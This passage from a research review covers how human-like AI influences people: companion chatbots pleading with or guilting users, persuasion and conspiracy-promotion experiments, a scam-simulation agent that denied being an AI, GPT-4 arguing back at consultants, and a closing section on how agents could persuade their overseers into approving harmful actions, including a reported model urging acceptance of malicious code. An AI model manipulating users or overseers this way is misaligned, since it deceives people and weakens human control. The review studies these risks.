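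Even so, people were often polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had replied after the manipulative message. In about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they did so courteously or otherwise softened their exit. After the plea, more than half were polite, and some reassured Jessie that it had been good company. Others were less moved, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Being polite took only a sentence or two, and most people still left as they had intended.

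In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the secret worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. The researchers did not include the plea in that experiment, so pleas may work better as people get to know a companion.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) describes pleas in longer relationships. The study used diaries and interviews to follow 16 young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for their love. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is too small to show how common such pleas are, and without a comparison group the study can't show how often they changed what people did. But it shows that existing products make the kind of appeal whose effect a short experiment may underestimate.

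### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

The UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran a much larger study of effects over time. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

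The researchers changed the chatbot's manner with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it processed text. Adding the full vector made the model, Meta's Llama 3.1, act warm and keen to form a relationship. It joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences. Subtracting the vector made it cold and formal. The trial randomly assigned people to five strengths of the vector, from −1 to +1. Unlike a written instruction, the vector kept working when a user asked the model to change its tone. The trial also varied whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

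People never found the relationship-seeking models more helpful than the relationship-avoiding ones, but at first they found them 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, that gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the relationship-seeking models and grown used to the others.

Over the same period, people's reported sadness that their conversations had ended rose by about 2 points a week overall, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking models. Kirk and colleagues compare the pattern to dependence, in which people go on wanting something they like less and less. They classed 23% of participants as showing this pattern, and estimated that the relationship-seeking models produced one extra case for every 23 people who used them.

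These signs of attachment are real but modest. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good, so part of the rise may be an ordinary response to a last day. People also came to feel less understood by the AI, which would be surprising if the bond were deepening. The dependence label applies to anyone whose liking fell and whose sadness rose, even if both changes were small. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 other studies of robots and chatbots. The review concluded that people can form meaningful connections with them, but that the evidence does not show true attachment or addiction.

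Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment by what people did. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down, and that they could either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned them nothing, yet 44% did it. In a parallel study of 1,506 people who had only one session with the AI, far fewer did. The odds of saying goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month, which implies a rate of about 28% after a single session:

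*0.44 ÷ 0.56 = 0.79; 0.79 ÷ 2.02 = 0.39; 0.39 ÷ 1.39 = 28%*

The researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of daily use, and those who stayed for the whole month may have been keener from the start. Daily use may therefore not account for all of the extra 16 points.

The relationship-seeking style did not itself raise the number of goodbyes. The rate was highest with moderately warm models but also high with the coldest one, and the averages for warm and cold models did not differ significantly. If repeated contact did cause the increase, it did so even with a model that avoided any kind of relationship. Some of these people may have said goodbye without liking the model, and 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse about it afterwards.

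Saying goodbye to the AI is not compliance either, since the AI had not asked for a goodbye and nobody tried to stop the shutdown. The closest measure to compliance was a set of questions about reliance, including whether people had used the AI's information or acted on its advice. The relationship-seeking models raised reliance by only 2.7 points out of 100. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised it about three times as much, by 8.6 points. Participants also did tasks in which the AI tried to influence their moral views and charitable donations, but Kirk and colleagues reserved those results for a separate paper.

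After a month with a relationship-seeking model, people rated AI systems 11 points higher on seeming conscious, and about 5 points higher on actually being conscious or having feelings, than people who had used a relationship-avoiding one. A single session had no detectable effect a month later on the belief that AI is actually conscious or has feelings. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious. But someone slightly more inclined to think that a system can suffer has slightly more reason to listen when it says it is suffering, and many people now use such systems for years.

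Liking, attachment and the wish for AI companionship all peaked when the model's warmth was set to about +0.5, and people reacted against the warmest model. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a natural warmth of about +0.3. A developer who chooses whichever model people prefer after one conversation would therefore probably end up near the level that produces the most attachment, even without aiming for it.

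### Users who resisted a model's retirement

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the standard model in ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some grieved. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and called the old model "a friend of my heart". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o and called the newer models "cold" and "soulless". It says the strength of the protests led OpenAI to temporarily bring GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI later announced that it would also stop offering the model to outside developers from February 2026.

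This is the closest thing to a real case in which attachment kept an AI system running after its developer had decided to replace it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who considers such attachment a safety concern in itself, because a model that is good at responding to emotions can lead its users to oppose its removal. This could happen even if the model never pleaded and had no wish to survive.

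But most of the campaign's messages were not about attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of a bond with the model in 402 of the 1,482 posts it analysed (27%), and in 93 of those, people also said they depended on the model for practical purposes. Other users complained that they had lost a tool they had carefully fitted to their work, or that a company had taken away a choice they were paying for. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests reading the campaign as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities, but that reading doesn't fit these complaints well. The 27% could be too low, since someone who misses a companion may prefer to complain in public about lost business. It could also be too high for ordinary users, who did not post.

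OpenAI also had a commercial reason to listen to unhappy customers. A hospital or bank that wanted to withdraw an internal system would face less such pressure. Users of other chatbots have also grieved. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved when a companion's personality was updated, and De Freitas and colleagues mention similar reactions when Replika removed its erotic role-play.

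### When an objection could be a reason

The robot's plea in the switch-off experiments was a trick, because the researchers wrote its lines and nobody thinks a Nao can fear the dark. But if a system had interests, its objection to being switched off could be a legitimate reason to stop and think, as a person's or an animal's objection would be. Researchers have taken this possibility seriously for some time. According to *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), the introduction to Bartneck's 2007 paper raised the idea that switching off a robot might be murder.

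*Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) covers Anthropic's decision to ban sustained and needless cruelty toward its Claude models. It reports that the company has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. The article also gives the opposing view of Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (TechSpot, 2026) adds his objection that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control.

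Suleyman's practical objection doesn't depend on his view of consciousness. A model that gives weight to its own welfare is more dangerous because it has a motive to resist shutdown, whether or not it feels anything. For the same reason, the objection can't show that models have no welfare. It applies to training a model to defend itself, and a company could forbid users to abuse a model, or study whether it has feelings, without training it that way. The separation would be imperfect, because later models may learn about such policies from their training text.

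An AI system's plea is poor evidence that the system has feelings. A dog's yelp is evidence of pain because dogs do not learn to yelp by imitating human accounts of pain. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many examples of people begging for their lives, and further training can reward whatever moves users. If a model would make the same plea equally often with or without feelings, hearing it should not change anyone's estimate of whether the feelings exist. Better evidence would have to come from other sources, such as research on what happens inside the model.

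This makes the usual distinction between persuasion and manipulation hard to apply. The man who left the robot on because a good human does not frighten others reasoned sensibly, but from a false belief that he could not check. A sincere plea from a system with real interests would not deceive anyone, but the person hearing it could not check it either. An overseer could therefore be justified in setting a plea aside and still do something wrong, if the system did have interests.

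The moral risk of switching off an AI system depends partly on what would be lost. Bartneck told Popular Science that people hesitate particularly when a robot would lose its memory or personality. Switching it off would also be hardest to defend in that case if the robot did have interests. A developer can usually stop a language model and keep a copy of it and the records of its conversations. Stopping it then destroys much less, and the developer can restart it if later evidence supports the objection to switching it off.

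## What conversational AI can get people to do

Most of what a chatbot writes consists of claims, reasons and recommendations, which users can check and dispute more easily than a companion's plea to stay. In experiments, current models have used these to change people's opinions, raise money, steer people into bad choices and persuade them of false claims. The best evidence suggests that their success depended more on how much information they supplied than on a human manner.

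### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 bonus

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities, reports four studies comparing AI models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The studies included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically of about 14 minutes, with a partner who argued for the proposal. The partner was either a person or one of six AI models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

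The researchers gave the human side several advantages. They ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered a top prize of £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

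| Persuader | Shift in opinion beyond the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies, and even the best of them, a coached debater, scored 4 points below the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

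Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but became only 1 point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

The fourth study tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money, rather than just change an answer on a scale. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere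 from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear whether the lead would hold for larger sums, because participants were giving away pennies they had only just received.

### Faster and longer messages

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and answered in under a second. To measure how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words per message and waited 92 seconds before sending each one. This version had no lead over the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

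Participants rated the slower AI 7.5 points higher for human-likeness on a 100-point scale, but it changed their opinions by 4.2 points less, a reduction of nearly a third. Their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them or how much they enjoyed the conversation. The slower AI's messages were also 240 words shorter, which could have masked a small benefit from seeming human. Any benefit from a human pace would still be much smaller than the benefit of the extra words.

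Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains most of the AI's advantage. The normal AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slower one made about 12. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

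The 89% makes the link look stronger than it would be in any one conversation, because group averages smooth out differences between people. The experiment also changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. A large number of claims might persuade people because each claim adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include one that a particular person cares about, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is on it.

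Earlier studies also found that supplying information makes AI more persuasive. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 British participants discussed politics with 19 language models. Models that included more facts were more persuasive, while tailoring the message to the person's attitudes and background did little. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in the same line of research, the researchers compared eight strategies, including storytelling and asking about people's views before making a case. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, making it 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction did.

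The AI's manner may still contribute to its persuasiveness. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader and gave more practical help, such as naming vegan brands. But GPT-4 also agreed with people more often, and they found it more pleasant to talk to. In the donation study, participants rated the AI as more empathetic and enjoyable than the canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test a slower AI in that study, so the evidence that information explains the AI's advantage covers opinions but not donations.

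This influence takes the form of persuasion, but nobody can check more than two claims a minute while holding a conversation. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). The total number of claims predicted opinion change better than the number of accurate ones. A model that makes more claims than people can check comes close to bypassing their judgement, even if it never flatters them or pretends to have feelings.

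Simon reports that in the British study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single written messages, depending on the model. This may be because a chatbot, unlike a fixed message, can answer the objection someone has just raised, rather than because people respond to it as a social partner.

### People argue less with a machine

Long, instant replies may leave people little time to think of objections. People may also be less inclined to object when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's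 initial view.

People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that they saw little point in arguing. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said that it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance.

This counts against the theory that people automatically treat computers as social actors, because people who applied the rules of human conversation to both partners would have argued equally with both. It also suggests that human-likeness could weaken an AI's influence by inviting people to argue. However, Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, and few people have strong feelings about when to exercise. Someone defending a deeply held political view might argue just as hard with a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling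 messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

Someone who asks an assistant for advice expects it to be on their side. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when it is not. The study gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either money (such as which product to buy) or emotional problems (such as how to handle a conflict). Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI.

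One version of the AI tried to help. A second had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option. A third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation techniques, including charm, guilt and urgency. The table shows how often people changed their preferred option.

| Change after the conversation | Helpful AI | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
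| Money: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Giving the AI a hidden aim raised the rate of harmful switches by about 33 percentage points for money decisions and 30 for emotional problems. The paper's abstract puts the rate for the helpful AI at 35.8% in the money decisions, but the effect size that Sabour and colleagues report fits the 28.3% in the table.

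Giving the manipulative AI a list of techniques, such as charm and guilt, added almost nothing to the rate of harmful choices compared with giving it only a hidden aim. This suggests that the techniques were not what influenced people, but the comparison is not clean because the AI with only the hidden aim was free to use them too. The list did make the manipulation easier to notice. In the money decisions, 28.9% of people who talked to the AI with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the AI with only the hidden aim. Most participants still described both AIs as helpful.

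These people had nothing at stake and knew little about the options beyond what the study and the assistant told them. Someone spending their own money might look for a second opinion. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) used questions closer to everyday life and found a much smaller overall effect. Its 1,035 participants each chose a realistic request for advice, about a career, health or a relationship, for example, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. They rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

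Some of the assistants had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user dependent on the AI, encouraging overwork or promoting sponsored products. Others had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, such as encouraging rest or pointing out cheaper alternatives. Assistants with a hidden aim of either kind moved beliefs by 5.8 points on average, compared with 1.4 points for assistants with none. The effect is small by the usual standard (0.20 standard deviations).

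The average combines assistants with harmful aims, which moved beliefs by about 10 points in the intended direction, and assistants with beneficial aims, which had no detectable effect. Shen and colleagues suggest that many people already agreed with the beneficial messages, which left little room for change. If so, the difference does not show that people find bad advice more convincing. Giving the harmful assistants the user's personality and background made little difference. They moved beliefs by 10.4 points with this information and 9.7 without it.

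### A week of friendly messages

Criminals already use this kind of influence in romance-baiting scams, where they befriend or court a stranger by text for weeks and then push them into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the friendly stage with 22 volunteers, who agreed to get to know two strangers over WhatsApp for seven days. One stranger was a person, and the other was an AI agent posing as one.

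The agent, which ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, imitated a person by splitting its replies into short messages, adding typos, waiting before answering, and restarting conversations that had gone quiet. It denied being an AI if anyone asked. When it forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, an excuse such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today" was enough. On the last day, both partners tried to get the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform.

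The participants trusted the AI significantly more, and 46% (10 of 22) installed the app it recommended, compared with 18% (4 of 22) for the human partner. However, the AI recommended a productivity app and the human partner a puzzle app, so some people may have preferred the productivity app itself. The human partners, recruited from a university, also had only six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues think that real scammers, who have months of practice and work under threat, would probably do better. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and some described it as a good listener, so they may have trusted it more partly because it was more attentive.

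The experiment shows that human-likeness is most useful to a manipulator in scams that offer friendship, because the victim must believe the friend is real. The typos and pauses protected that belief. Both partners appeared to be human, so the experiment did not test whether human-like cues make a machine more persuasive when people know it is a machine.

### Arguing for false beliefs

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested claims that were nearly all false, whereas the policy proposals in the debating study had respectable arguments on both sides. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the theory by text with an AI model that the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it.

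| Model | Rise in belief when told to argue for the theory | Fall in belief when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |

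Arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive than arguing against it unless the researchers told the model to be accurate. Standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories roughly as readily and effectively as a version with its safeguards removed. All the participants were unsure at the start, so the results do not show that an AI could persuade a firm sceptic.

Corrections worked well. In the first study, people had a second conversation that revealed the AI had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately and addressed exactly what each person had just read, which rarely happens when someone is misled in ordinary life.

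Telling the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the rise in belief by nearly two-thirds, while leaving it about as good at arguing against the theories. Part of the reduction came because the model did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. In the remaining conversations, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context, which checking its claims one by one would not reveal.

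GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without any instruction to be accurate. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in most conversations and lowered belief in it by 14 points on average. So developers can build a model that largely resists such instructions, though Claude, Gemini and Grok followed them 88% to 97% of the time. An instruction to be accurate is less useful against someone who wants to mislead people, since they would leave it out.

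People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, perhaps because they believed the AI was accurate. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Experience may teach people to be careful, but the study did not test that explanation.

The AI changed what people were willing to say publicly much more when it argued against a theory than when it argued for one. In the last study, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said whether they would share it. The proportion willing to post in favour of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it. The increase after the AI argued for it was at most 9 points and was not statistically significant.

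### Large effects in studies, few signs outside them

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI beats expert persuaders in experiments but argues that this has not carried over to the real world. Every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so Tadepalli expects their influence to be visible by now, but finds no evidence of it. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run several of the experiments, also sees little evidence so far that anyone is using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, takes a similar view of current systems but warns that people understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its ability in mathematics or hacking.

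Simon and Tadepalli both think getting people's attention is the main obstacle. In the debating study, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, and participants were paid to take part. Few voters would read that much from a campaign they had not asked to hear from. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful saving but not enough to transform an election.

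The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared. Repeated conversations might sustain an effect, but people may also return to their earlier opinions. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that participants stayed partly anchored to their first views even after repeated exposure to a model's arguments.

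*Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, a sceptical literature review, adds that human manipulation is much less effective than its reputation suggests. For instance, flattery reliably makes people like the flatterer but does not reliably benefit the flatterer. Similarly, people liked some human-like agents more without following them more. According to the review, long-term dependence on AI companions is a bigger danger than a single clever conversation. The month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots found only modest signs of attachment.

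AI persuasion may already be used in places where nobody publishes results. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from scam operations between late 2024 and 2025, and all reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages to victims. The interviews show that criminals find the models useful, but not that the models have made victims easier to deceive. Insiders also said trafficked workers still cost less than a fully automated system.

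An effect of a few points would also be hard to notice. A voter persuaded by a chatbot looks like any other voter, and only an experiment with a control group could detect a lasting shift of 2 points. This weakens Tadepalli's argument against modest effects but hardly affects the argument against dramatic ones, since people would surely notice an AI that could talk most of a country into something.

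Others expect AI to become more skilled at persuasion. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that an AI could become extremely persuasive without deceit, by finding actions that benefit both itself and the other person and presenting true evidence for them. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) grants that AI is within the human range today but thinks it could soon become much more persuasive than the best humans. Both are forecasts, and more skill would not by itself get people to pay attention.

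Human-likeness may matter most at that earlier stage, when a system is trying to get people's attention, and do little afterwards. The truck drivers on the freight platform responded less often once they knew that a chatbot was calling, whereas Tomaino's participants, who were already in a conversation, yielded more to a partner they believed was an AI. But a system does not always have to win attention. Hundreds of millions of people bring their own questions to chatbots every week, so an assistant with a hidden aim would already have an audience, and an overseer is paid to read what the system writes.

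## How an AI could influence the people who oversee it

An overseer may have to decide whether an AI agent can merge code, pay an invoice or delete old records, often after reading the agent's own explanation of why it should. If the agent can talk the overseer into approving things they ought to refuse, the check fails even though a person is still carrying it out. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, write that researchers have acknowledged this threat but have not yet studied it systematically. The argument that it is serious has four premises:

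1. Overseers respond to advice, arguments and pleas much as participants in experiments do.
2. A capable model can produce these kinds of influence and choose among them for a particular person.
3. Something gives the model a reason to do so, such as an instruction, training that rewards human approval, or a goal of its own.
4. Nothing about the overseer's situation blocks the effect.

Experiments directly show that models can influence people in this way, and that trained professionals sometimes give up a correct judgement for a machine's wrong one. Direct evidence also shows that models pursue hidden aims when instructed to. Most of the other evidence applies to overseers only by analogy, because few of the people in these experiments had the job of approving or stopping an AI's work.

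### Professionals who question an AI's answer

The closest evidence is a study of management consultants, described in Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. In the study, 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and looked at what happened when the consultants questioned the model's answer.

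When consultants questioned its work, GPT-4 stuck to its conclusion and argued harder. It first added statistics that supported its recommendation. If the consultant kept pushing, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but didn't change its recommendation. After further questions, it used a still wider mix of appeals, including references to what "we" had worked out together. Checking the work therefore exposed the consultants to both a large amount of information and a human-like manner.

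The study provides better evidence about what GPT-4 wrote than about how its replies affected the consultants. Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation because of these replies, and mentions no comparison group whose AI answered questions neutrally. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models may admit mistakes more readily or defend them better.

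In medical studies, some radiologists and pathologists gave up correct judgements after software showed them only a rating or an estimate, with no argument for it. Whether people think such advice comes from a machine may not matter much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as an AI's. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whichever label it had. An AI might therefore mislead an overseer just by giving a plausible wrong answer, even if it seems neither human nor especially accurate.

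The evidence for emotional appeals is much weaker. In one experiment, most students switched off a small robot that begged them not to. Such experiments also can't show how long an engineer would hesitate to stop an agent that was deleting the wrong files.

Specialists disagree about how large the combined effect would be. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers to estimate how much a misaligned AI (one with aims its developers did not intend) could raise the chance of a decision that weakens human control. The average estimate was about 20 to 30 percentage points, but answers for a single situation ranged from under 5 points to over 30. They differed partly because some researchers who gave low estimates expected other safeguards to catch the problem before persuasion mattered. These estimates are guesses, and Levy and colleagues have not yet run the experiments that could replace them.

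### Producing the influence and fitting it to a person

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested whether a model can manipulate people on demand. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, while others read a set of cards that favoured one side.

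The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version of the experiment, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, including guilt, fear and false urgency. In the other, they named no tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies in the first version contained at least one of eight such tactics, compared with 8.8% in the second. Another language model identified the tactics, so the exact percentages depend on its judgement. Still, the model could manipulate when told to, and giving it a goal was enough to produce some manipulation.

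The tactics did not work reliably. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. On investments, the version with tactics more often strengthened a view that someone already held, but it was no better at reversing one. On supplements, it reversed more views, while the version without tactics was worse than the cards at strengthening them. Overall, the number of manipulative replies did not consistently predict success. Similarly, in Sabour and colleagues' earlier experiment, a list of techniques added almost nothing to the effect of a hidden aim.

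It is less clear that a model can pick the right approach for a particular person. Akbulut and colleagues describe conflicting findings. Matz and colleagues found that messages tailored to someone's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while other researchers found only small gains from personalisation. The findings may conflict partly because the researchers defined personalisation differently.

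These studies mostly gave the model a profile. An AI that works with the same overseer every day could have a more useful record of which explanations that person has accepted. It might show that one reviewer rarely opens attachments on a Friday, or that another approves almost anything that mentions a customer's deadline. No one has tested whether models would use such a record or how much it would help them. The consultants' experience shows that a model can change its approach during a conversation, but it doesn't show that each change suited the person.

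The risk doesn't depend entirely on tailoring. In the studies of political persuasion, supplying a lot of information worked better than adapting to the listener. A model could therefore persuade its overseers even if it gave them all the same long, plausible explanation.

### Where a reason would come from

The simplest reason an AI might try to influence its overseers is that someone instructed it to. A supplier might tell its AI sales agent to get orders approved, and the agent would then have to win over the customer's purchasing officer. This part of the argument has direct evidence, since models given a hidden aim have pursued it in several experiments. When an AI follows such an instruction, it has no wishes of its own, and whoever wrote the instruction is responsible.

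Training could also lead an AI to influence its overseers without anyone intending it. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that training models on people's short-term preferences may select for influence. If raters prefer a fluent defence of a recommendation to a more accurate admission that it may be wrong, training will make fluent defences more common. The model can learn this persuasive habit without planning to evade oversight.

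The researchers who studied the consultants have a similar explanation. They think GPT-4 argued back because its makers had designed it for engagement and repeated use. This is an inference, since they did not compare the model before and after the relevant training. GPT-4 may have argued back only because language models tend to continue in line with what they have already written.

A company could create a more direct incentive by training an agent on its reviewers' decisions. If approvals count as successes, training rewards good requests but also any wording that gets bad requests approved. The agent would then learn from reviewers' mistakes how to cause more of them. Reviewers would have trouble noticing, because each request would look a little more reasonable than the last.

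There is the least evidence for models trying to influence overseers in pursuit of their own goals. Levy and colleagues expect leading models to manipulate people very rarely by default. They also report that during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, a model tried, unprompted, to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Even an ordinary task can give a model a reason to influence its overseers, because if the task requires approval, persuading the approver is one way to finish it.

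### How overseers differ from study participants

Expertise protects overseers to some extent. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, but they were judging the kind of images they had read for years. An overseer may have to approve work that the AI does better or faster than any person, and *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research in which automation bias grew as checking became more complex. Expertise also fades when people only monitor an automated process, because they get little practice at the work itself. They still need that skill in the rare cases when the machine goes wrong.

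Most study participants meet a system once, whereas an overseer may see it hundreds of times and learn its habits, including how it pleads or pads out a weak case. But after 500 good requests, the overseer can reasonably expect the next one to be good too, and may therefore approve a bad one.

The AI's effect on political opinions had mostly disappeared some months later. This is not reassuring for oversight, because an overseer only has to be convinced long enough to click "approve". If the agent then sends the money, the overseer can't get it back by changing their mind later.

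An overseer who may lose their job for approving a disastrous request ought to be more careful than someone in a drone simulation or an imaginary shopping decision, who has nothing to lose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. But the effect of accountability depends on what the overseer has to answer for. If a manager complains about every delay but nobody audits approvals, the overseer has an incentive to say yes.

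Overseers also know that they are dealing with an AI, which the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion studies were not told. Knowing this may not help, because Tomaino's participants argued less when they thought their partner was an AI. A general warning that the system makes mistakes also differs from a warning that it may be trying to influence the decision. Levy and colleagues point out that a failed attempt to influence the overseer could backfire, because a specious argument may make the overseer trust the AI less.

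Finally, nearly everyone in these experiments decided alone, whereas an overseer with doubts can ask a colleague. But being in a group does not always make people more cautious, as the groups who let a robot into a dormitory showed. A second reviewer who has read the same persuasive explanation may also make the same mistake as the first.

None of these differences clearly blocks the effect, and some probably increase it. This conclusion comes from considering each part of an overseer's situation separately. An experiment that tested real overseers with an AI that had something to gain would be much better evidence.

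### An illustration: contested flags

The numbers in this example are invented, except for one borrowed rate. An AI agent sends a reviewer 1,000 requests, of which 20 should be refused. The reviewer flags 18 of the 20. If the flags stand, the 2 missed requests get through.

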